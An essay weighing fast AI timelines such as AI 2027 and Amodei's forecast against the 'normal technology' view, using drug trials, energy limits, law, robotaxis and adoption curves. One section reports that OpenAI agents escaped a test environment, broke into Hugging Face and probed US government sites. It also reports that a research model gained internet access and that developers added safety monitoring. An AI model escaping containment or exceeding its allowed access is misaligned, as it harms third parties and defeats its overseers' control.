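- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
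- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many reliable transistors, for example.

Amodei lists the same limits a sceptic might, but still argues for a tenfold speed-up. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. Ten such discoveries a year would yield 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent limits progress more than experiment time does. He stops short of a hundredfold speed-up because experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error, each of which takes time.

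One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use, but part of that delay was a wait for data. Researchers did not work out what the repeated sequences were for until 2005, when they compared the DNA between the repeats with viral genomes that others had sequenced, which even a cleverer biologist would not have had in 1990.

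Discoveries also have to become treatments. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, which need huge studies to show any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei thinks delays of around a year per drug, with many drugs in testing at once, would fit the forecast.

### Eleven years for one drug

Rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, shows how far current drug development is from a one-year timeline. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with a median survival of about two to four years after diagnosis. At the end of 2019, Insilico's software identified TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a treatment target for the disease. Other software then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical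 models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in the Phase 3 trial, the large study that normally decides whether a drug is approved. The remaining dates below come from the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). The dates for the earlier patient trial come from Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*.

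| Stage | Dates | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | AI-aided design and laboratory tests |
| Safety work | Mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 | Preclinical studies and trials in healthy people |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 | Nine months of enrolment, 12 weeks of dosing, follow-up |
| Between trials | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | Analysis, publication and preparation |
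| Phase 3 enrolment, 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Finding patients |
| Last patient's treatment | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 | 52 weeks of dosing |
| Results to approval | November 2029 to September 2030 | 10 | Analysis, application and review |

The whole path takes 129 months, or nearly 11 years, if the trial succeeds and there are no delays. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early discovery at 2.5 to 4 years, and a 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, puts it at 3 to 5. By those figures, AI saved 1 to 3.5 years, shortening the path by 9% to 25%. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt and other reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if the software had found the drug in an afternoon, approval would still have been more than nine years away.

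Biology accounts for little of that time, though. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in one trial and 52 in the other, about 15 months in total. Enrolment takes 35 months, and another 25 passed between the last patient's exit from Phase 2a and the first dose in Phase 3. With 320 patients at about 50 sites over 26 months, each site has to find only one patient every four months. Insilico counts more than three million people with the disease, so a company with more money and more sites could go faster. Kapoor and colleagues treat identifying the clinical trial as the bottleneck as a first step, to be followed by asking how to make testing quicker.

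A stronger drug would help, as Amodei argues. For a given statistical power,

patients needed ∝ (variation between patients / size of effect)²

If a drug worked twice as well as its trial's planners assumed, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients. Rentosertib's trial would need 80 instead of 320, and at the same rate of recruitment it would enrol them in six and a half months. Treatment would still take 52 weeks, and the smaller trial would miss more side effects. If half the patients take the drug, a side effect that affects one person in a hundred has a 67% chance of not appearing among the 40 treated patients in the smaller trial, compared with 20% among the 160 in the larger one.

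Nobody yet knows how well rentosertib works. In Phase 2a, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. Several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials in the past decade. This one programme also can't show what much more capable AI would achieve, because today's AI contributed mainly to its first stage.

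### Parallel trials and simulated patients

Running experiments in parallel produces more results but doesn't produce the first one any sooner. A hundred year-long trials run at once give a hundred results after a year. This is a large gain if the trials are independent, and Amodei thinks most major discoveries are. Parallel trials help less when each experiment depends on the results of the last. In ten years, a team can learn from two rounds of four-year trials or ten rounds of one-year trials.

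AI could also increase the number of new medicines by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in ten now reaches patients and AI raised that to three in ten, the same trials would produce three times as many drugs. This may matter more than the months saved in discovery, but the evidence will take years because it must come from trial results.

Simulation could shorten each round of experiments. Amodei hopes for cell and animal models, or computer simulations, that predict much more accurately what will happen in people. Researchers would have to check a simulation against data from real patients before relying on it, and no such data exist for a new kind of drug. Simulation could still rule out bad candidates early, so fewer would fail in the slow trials.

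Existing data do contain clues that people have missed. To validate the software that chose TNIK as a drug target, Ren and colleagues trained its target-finding models on data published before a certain date, then checked whether the models picked targets that drug companies took up later. A target that companies pursue may still fail in patients, so the test is stronger evidence that AI can predict what will interest researchers than that it can predict which targets will work in patients.

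### How much room is left above skilled people

In some fields, more data might not help much either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Human limitations leave machines enormous room to outperform people at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

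The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, makes the argument precise. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Lower scores are better, and no forecaster can remove the first term. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 50% expects a score of 0.25, a skilled forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22, and a perfect one who says 70% expects 0.21. The skilled forecaster already has three quarters of the possible improvement over saying 50%.

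But "true probability" depends on what the forecaster can know. If further evidence shows that the event is 90% likely, the minimum error falls from 0.21 to 0.09. The room for improvement therefore depends on how much evidence people are failing to use, which in weather forecasting turned out to be quite a lot. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), found that it had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at five days, but had predicted their strength only about as well.

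Expert forecasters and physics-based models had worked on hurricanes for decades without reaching the limit of what could be predicted. The AI model learned largely from past weather, so the gain didn't have to wait for a new generation of satellites. Weather suits this approach because the archive is vast and every forecast can be checked within days. Elections are harder to predict this way because there are far fewer of them to learn from and voters change their behaviour. The hurricane result also fits Amodei's caution about chaos, since the gain was only one day, though an extra day is very useful to a town that may have to evacuate.

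A modest average advantage in persuasion could matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. If an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking an employee into handing over a password, and tries a thousand employees independently, the chance of at least one success is 63%. An AI can make those attempts cheaply without being any more persuasive than a skilled fraudster.

### Electricity, equipment and robots

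Even progress made entirely on computers needs buildings and power. *AI 2027* assumes that computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, but the electricity supply may not allow that. In *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026, data centres double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency reported that growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and developers won't build all of them.

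AI's electricity use is growing quickly for an electricity system, but slowly compared with what superintelligence roadmaps assume. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Earlier in 2026, IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projected that their use would triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. For computing power to triple every year on that supply, computing per kilowatt-hour would have to increase 2.4-fold each year. With 2025's faster growth in electricity use, it would only have to double. Either rate would be remarkable for chips to sustain for five years.

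Developers are already looking for ways to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, but this lengthens the queue for gas turbines. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, and the agency estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants could supply data centres worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

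These limits affect a roadmap for 2027 much less than one for 2032. The computing power available next year will come mostly from sites already running or under construction, and a leading laboratory can outbid other users for it. By Greenblatt's formula, halving the growth of training compute over a longer period would slow overall progress by a sixth, and by more if researchers also had fewer chips for experiments. Algorithms would have to improve a quarter faster to make up for that one-sixth loss. Such a construction delay would postpone superintelligence without ruling it out.

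Proponents expect AI to solve the construction problem as well, by designing robots that build power plants, laboratories and more robots. The timing then depends on how quickly such an industry can double. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which means ten years if each takes a year, or two and a half years if each takes three months. No AI-run industry exists yet, so nobody has measured how fast one would double. Today's factories would have to build the first robots, which would compete for the same chips and electrical equipment. Erdil accepts that machines building machines could eventually make growth explosive, but expects that growth to follow broad automation, not to be how a laboratory full of AI researchers achieves it in a year or two.

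## Laws, professions and organisations

Regardless of the law, a superintelligence would have to wait for cells to grow and power stations to open. It would also need permission from institutions such as regulators, who decide which cars may carry passengers, and courts, which decide who may argue a case. Kapoor and colleagues think technological determinists often ignore these obstacles.

The complaint is a little unfair, since both *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay allow for some institutional delays. But institutions slow events very little in *AI 2027*. The Pentagon's procurement rules delay one customer, not the research, and the oversight committee makes its big decision late in the story.

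The two sides also disagree about what intelligence can achieve by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from power, the ability to make things happen. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines their view alongside *AI 2027*, gives their main example, which is that people today control their surroundings far better than their distant ancestors did, with nearly the same genes. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (2025), a podcast with Nidhi Singh, Kapoor argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real power. A proponent can reply that if tools and organisation made the difference for people, a system that invents tools and coordinates a million copies of itself might gain in years the control that took people millennia.

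### How institutions slow a tool down

Some uses of AI need approval in advance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, needed the California Public Utilities Commission to approve its expansion into Sacramento. Where the law doesn't require approval, fear of liability can also slow adoption. An organisation may have to pay damages if its AI gives bad advice, and where the law is unclear nobody can say how much. Licensing goes further by reserving a kind of work for people with a particular qualification, however well an AI could do it.

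Large organisations add their own checks. Before staff can use a new system, a bank or ministry may review the supplier's contract, its security and its handling of confidential data. AI models change so quickly that a slow review leaves staff with outdated ones. Suppose a ministry takes 12 months to review each model. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, by the time staff can use the approved model, the newest ones can handle tasks ten times as long as it can. The ministry still gets every improvement, so a fixed delay like this postpones each effect by a year but doesn't slow the growth.

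Organisations also have to redesign jobs around AI tools. If an AI takes a minute to write a report that used to take two days, but the committee that reads it still meets once a month, the client may notice no difference. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, write that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products, because firms need time to change how they work and train people to use the tools.

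### Who acts on a hospital alarm

Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that a tool catches 23 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 930. It classifies about 81% of patients correctly, but only about one in seven of its alerts is for a patient with sepsis. A tool that never raised an alert would classify 93% of patients correctly and miss every case of sepsis.

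A more accurate model would miss fewer patients, but the hospital would still have to decide who may act on the model's alerts. It could have a doctor respond, allow a nurse to start antibiotics, or let the software order the drugs itself. Each option is faster than the one before and leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. The choice depends partly on accuracy, but the hospital, its insurers and the professions also have to agree on who is responsible for a wrong prescription, and patients will still have to wait for a doctor if they keep one in charge of every case.

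In July 2025 Kapoor gave the continuing demand for radiologists as an example of AI assisting a profession without replacing it. That is evidence about the AI systems of the time, and hospitals might be willing to hand over more work to a much more reliable system.

A profession can share its work with others, but in medicine this took a new qualification and a lobbying campaign. In the early 1960s, nurses and doctors set up training programmes and persuaded the American Medical Association to create the role of nurse practitioner, which allowed nurses to do some work that had belonged to doctors. Curl and colleagues cite the economist David Autor, who thinks similar new roles could let people do more expert work with AI's help.

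### Cheaper legal documents, equally expensive disputes

American states forbid practising law without a licence, but they define "practice" vaguely. New York lets people who are sued over a debt reply by ticking boxes on a form. One box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. More than 70% of defendants in debt cases lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and sued to establish that this help was protected speech. A federal judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong test.

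An AI could explain the legal doctrine of laches to anyone with a phone, but a company that offered this service would risk fines or prosecution. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal paperwork, faced legal action over unauthorised practice of law in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2024. In one settlement, it agreed to compensate customers and change its business model. The company has survived, so rules against unauthorised practice don't always prevent a service, but they make it more expensive and less useful.

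Curl and colleagues argue that even if these rules disappeared, disputes might cost as much as before, because clients pay for outcomes, such as a favourable settlement, that depend on doing better than the other side. If AI cuts the cost of each document by 80% and both sides produce five times as many, both clients pay what they paid before and neither gains an advantage.

Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. Lawyers could search them faster but had far more to search, and each side could raise the other's costs by demanding or handing over too much. Among the 200 largest American companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. One association of defence lawyers, which had an obvious interest in the subject, estimated that the parties exchanged more than 1,000 pages for every page that reached a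 trial. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the rise in spending.

Judges' capacity is the next limit. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel makes a rough prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel also calculates that moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid funding to the federal courts, which have a budget of $9.4 billion, would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Even with that increase, each judge's workload would grow by about 54% if cases doubled. Judges could use AI too, and one early report suggests that it is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster. Curl and colleagues want people to keep the final decision, but they present this as a value judgement, not a forecast.

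The argument is weaker outside disputes, because work such as drafting a will doesn't involve beating an opponent. A 2017 survey found that lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work, so an AI that finds clients and chases payments could lower prices without giving any legal advice. In disputes, though, clients might see little benefit even if all lawyers started using AI next year.

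### Seventeen years of driverless cars

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to an NBC News extract on Human Progress. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to use its cars within five years. After *AI as Normal Technology* was published in 2025, *Lab vs. Life* pointed out that Waymo's service still didn't extend to freeways or snow.

Once Waymo's robotaxi service worked, it grew quickly. Weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every 6.6 months (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By September the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October Waymo announced that it planned to add nearly 250 square miles of territory within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly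 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's growth in California has been slower. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used regulatory data to calculate about 357,000 rides a week there in September. This was 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the April peak. Remote staff still had to help cars about four times per 100 rides.

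Regulators weren't responsible for all 17 years, because for much of that time the cars weren't good enough. Waymo itself stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. In August the Commission approved service across 18 counties, up from five in Waymo's previous filing. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so it now has permission to operate in more of California than it serves. Elsewhere, a company can't easily get a permit from a city or state that hasn't decided how to issue one. *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview, notes that progress can be slower in places without a regulatory framework.

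Sceptics of short timelines can point to the long wait for a self-driving car that people trusted on public roads, while proponents can cite tenfold growth in the 22 months after May 2024. The case is a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted for bookkeeping or translation, which carry no risk of road accidents.

### Laws, lawsuits and pauses

Most of the rules so far concern the use of AI, but governments have also begun to regulate the companies that develop it, which could delay the earlier steps in the roadmaps. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the starting dates of three state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe some of the companies' duties in California and Illinois.

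| State law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

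New York's registration rule applies to developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its examples include a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any developer the rule covers. The state attorney general now has a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

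These duties are mainly to publish, report and submit to inspection. None of the three states requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model, so the laws will probably have little direct effect on timelines. They may have more effect after an accident, when a regulator or a court can compare what the company did with what it had promised.

Two lawsuits seek much more. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. The non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence are both unlawful under California's unfair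 competition law. If they won, the second step of the roadmaps would be illegal for five of the companies most likely to take it. No court has ruled, and the legal theory is untested.

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory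 had identified.

OpenAI had already slowed down on its own initiative. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the public heard of this pause within hours of learning that OpenAI's agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

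The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped on those days, the company would have lost less than a quarter of one doubling at METR's rate. The hold on the largest run may have set it back further, but in August OpenAI gave no end date for it. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered every experiment and the company bought no extra chips, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress would slow by about 5%. So the restraints of 2026 have delayed OpenAI by weeks, and interruptions would have to be far longer to make a roadmap wrong by years.

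### Government action in AI 2027 and in 2026

In *AI 2027*, the American government gets seriously involved only in autumn 2027, after a memo leaks. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the scenario's original timelines forecast, considered this one of the scenario's weak points. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than the scenario did, which would give governments more time to intervene. They noted that new American tariffs on foreign chip suppliers had arrived the day before the scenario was published, and that the scenario left out such government action for the sake of the story. They thought such action might turn out to be the most important consideration of all.

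Events have partly supported them. Institutions acted in 2026, despite rapid AI progress and before any laboratory had announced a superhuman AI researcher. But the White House, which has a major role in the scenario, has held back. Condon quotes Donald Trump as refusing to put "brakes" on AI because the United States is ahead of China. The pressure has come from state legislatures, a state attorney general, non-profits and OpenAI's own staff. That may change, since Swenson reports that the Democrats won back Congress in November and stress the need for regulation.

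The Hugging Face attack also suggests how a faster roadmap could provoke more resistance. More capable agents can cause more serious accidents, which give regulators a stronger reason to act than forecasts do. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo provokes a similar reaction, but the scenario treats the response as one decision near the end. In 2026, several smaller incidents each gave people outside the laboratories a chance to respond.

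### Laboratories as their own customers

Proponents have a strong reply to much of this, which is that a laboratory doesn't need a medical licence, a city permit or a customer's security review to use its own AI for its own research. In *AI 2027*, nearly all the decisive work happens inside a fictional company called OpenBrain, so superintelligence can arrive without any change to the rules for hospitals and courts.

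FutureSearch doubted that any laboratory would devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, as the scenario requires. At the time, OpenAI talked more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. OpenAI researchers' own use of AI has since grown greatly, so the doubt looks weaker now, although no laboratory has published figures showing that internal use takes most of its resources.

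A company may not need permission to run an AI system internally, but outsiders may still sue over what the system does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, and the attack led to a lawsuit. The non-profits' lawsuit goes further by challenging self-improvement itself.

If the reply is right, it answers the objection to the dates for the second step and perhaps the third, but not the fourth, because an AI that only its developer uses has not spread to other organisations. A forecaster can therefore accept the internal-use argument and still expect hospitals and courts to change slowly.

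### Competition and sudden changes in the rules

Competition makes restraint harder for both companies and governments. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it had no need to, according to The Next Web. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both create special economic zones where a robot economy can grow without the usual bureaucracy, since neither wants to fall behind.

Yet OpenAI paused twice while its competitors continued. Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and that Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also said that competition drives progress and that the best AI systems are vital to national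 security, which shows how hard it would be to agree on such limits.

Competition affects users as well. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules could adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else. This is plausible for work that crosses borders easily, such as software or translation. It is less plausible for emergency care, because a hospital in Ohio doesn't lose emergency patients to a better-equipped one abroad.

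Rules do sometimes change quickly. Curl and colleagues note that Uber and Airbnb accepted fines, grew fast and became so common that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise them. Arizona acted more deliberately when it let people who aren't lawyers own law firms. The number of businesses authorised under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025.

Utah tried a similar reform, and its numbers fell from 39 to 11 over the same period. The state's supreme court had made it harder to qualify after lawyers and business groups petitioned it, although the office in charge had received only 20 complaints in total. Arizona's judges were petitioned too, but resisted the pressure. A barrier can evidently survive even when removing it has clear benefits and draws few complaints, because the people it protects may be better organised than the people who would gain.

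### Bottlenecks that people can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan treat bottlenecks, including clinical trials, as the starting point of analysis. They are founding a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study how to remove the bad ones. They object to delay for its own sake, and cite as an example the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

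In law, each obstacle has a possible reform. Seven states have created a tier of legal adviser below a full lawyer, and ten more are considering one. A judge can appoint one neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own. Parties who don't want to wait for a human judge could agree to arbitration by AI, although scholars disagree about whether federal law allows it. Legislatures could also pay for more judges.

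Regulatory reform takes time and can go wrong. In 2007 Britain's Parliament created a board to oversee competing regulators of legal services. Two bodies that grew out of the professional associations still regulate 90% of legal professionals in England and Wales. In 2024 the board criticised one of them for failing to act effectively before a law firm collapsed.

This approach weakens the simplest sceptical forecast, which assumes that future delays will be as long as past ones. If Arizona can open its legal market in three years, past delays are a poor guide to how long the next one must last. But the approach gives little support to forecasts of wide effects in law or medicine in 2027 or 2028, because many of the reforms would need to be well under way now.

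Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy depends partly on people choosing to be cautious. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They expect people to keep control of AI partly because they think people should. *Lab vs. Life* divides their case into a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice is not to abandon caution. Someone who shares their view of the technology could still expect much faster change if companies and governments ignore their advice.

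## How quickly people and firms take up a new technology

Even when the law allows an AI tool and nobody in the organisation objects to it, people need time to learn what it is good for and rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their forecast on how long this takes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published two weeks after *AI 2027*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because each of the four stages from invention to diffusion has its own speed limit.

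### A limit at every stage

In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Models can do things that they can't yet do reliably |
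| Adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

A breakthrough in the first row does not by itself change the rows below it. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical models, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

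"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason adoption is slow, because mistakes are hard to find in a complicated model. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This made it look accurate in testing, but a hospital needs the warning before anyone prescribes them.

Slow adoption also delays the next round of innovation, because developers learn about a product's flaws from its users. In an interview for O'Reilly, Narayanan said the last stage takes the longest because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to adapt. Misuse is an exception because, as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026, an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to change its habits.

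### How factories electrified

Critics' main historical example comes from economic historian Paul David, who studied the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who electrified early replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's account, reports that this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity.

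The gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own small motor. Without the heavy shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Workers had more autonomy in the new plants, so owners also had to hire and train people differently. Firms in one industry after another had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

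The dynamo dates from the 1870s, and factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it, according to *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that electricity did not show up in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. David thought computers were following the same path, and the IMF (2025) expects that AI will also need new kinds of organisation before it reaches its full potential.

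In David's history, owners were slow to buy electric motors and then waited a long time for a return on them. A survey that asked owners whether they used electricity would have shown when the first delay ended, but not when the second did.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also cites political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that countries gain more economic power by spreading a technology such as electricity through many industries than by inventing it first. A country with the best AI laboratory could therefore fall behind one with more ordinary engineers who can put a slightly worse model to use.

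### The arithmetic of an adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology newsletter, 2026) describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning, in which early adopters show others what is possible, and the others try it and keep what works for them. On this account, people are taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way.

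If people learn mainly from existing users, adoption is fastest when there are plenty of users to learn from and plenty of others left to convert. The simplest curve with this property is the logistic:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the time in years, t₀ is the date when half of everyone has adopted, and k sets the speed. The exponential term equals 9 when the share is 10%, and 1/9 when the share is 90%, so

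years from 10% to 90% = 2 × ln 9 / k ≈ 4.4 / k

If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate k per year, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes about 10 years when k = 0.44 and about 40 years when k = 0.11. Much of the disagreement over whether AI will spread within years or decades is about the value of k.

Early data can't show how quickly a technology will spread, partly because they don't reveal how many firms will eventually adopt it. Adoption may level off at 20% or 50% of firms, but the formula assumes that it reaches everybody. A more general version multiplies the right-hand side by a ceiling. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. A logistic curve with any ceiling above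 10% can pass exactly through both figures. Three such curves are below.

| Ceiling | k | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of firms | 0.72 | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 50% of firms | 0.54 | 15.0% | 39.5% |
| 100% of firms | 0.50 | 15.5% | 58% |

The forecasts are only two percentage points apart a year after the second figure, but four years later the highest is about three times the lowest.

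Nobody can check even the one-year forecasts, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The new question covers AI use in "any of its business functions", including uses such as marketing and customer service (Federal Reserve, 2026). The chart in Poleg's *Firms using AI* shows a break between the old and new series so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth.

The new series is too short to give a better estimate. The share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If the share rose from 17% to 20% over those 20 weeks, and every firm will eventually adopt, the logistic growth rate k is about 0.52 per year and going from 10% to 90% takes eight and a half years. If it rose only to 19%, going from 10% to 90% takes more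 than twelve years. A difference of one percentage point, which is small for a survey, therefore changes the estimate by about four years.

### What the surveys count

Survey estimates of how many people and firms use AI now also differ, mostly because the surveys count different things. The table lists some of the American figures. Those for individuals in 2025 come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and most of those for firms come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

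| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used generative AI | 40% | August 2024 |
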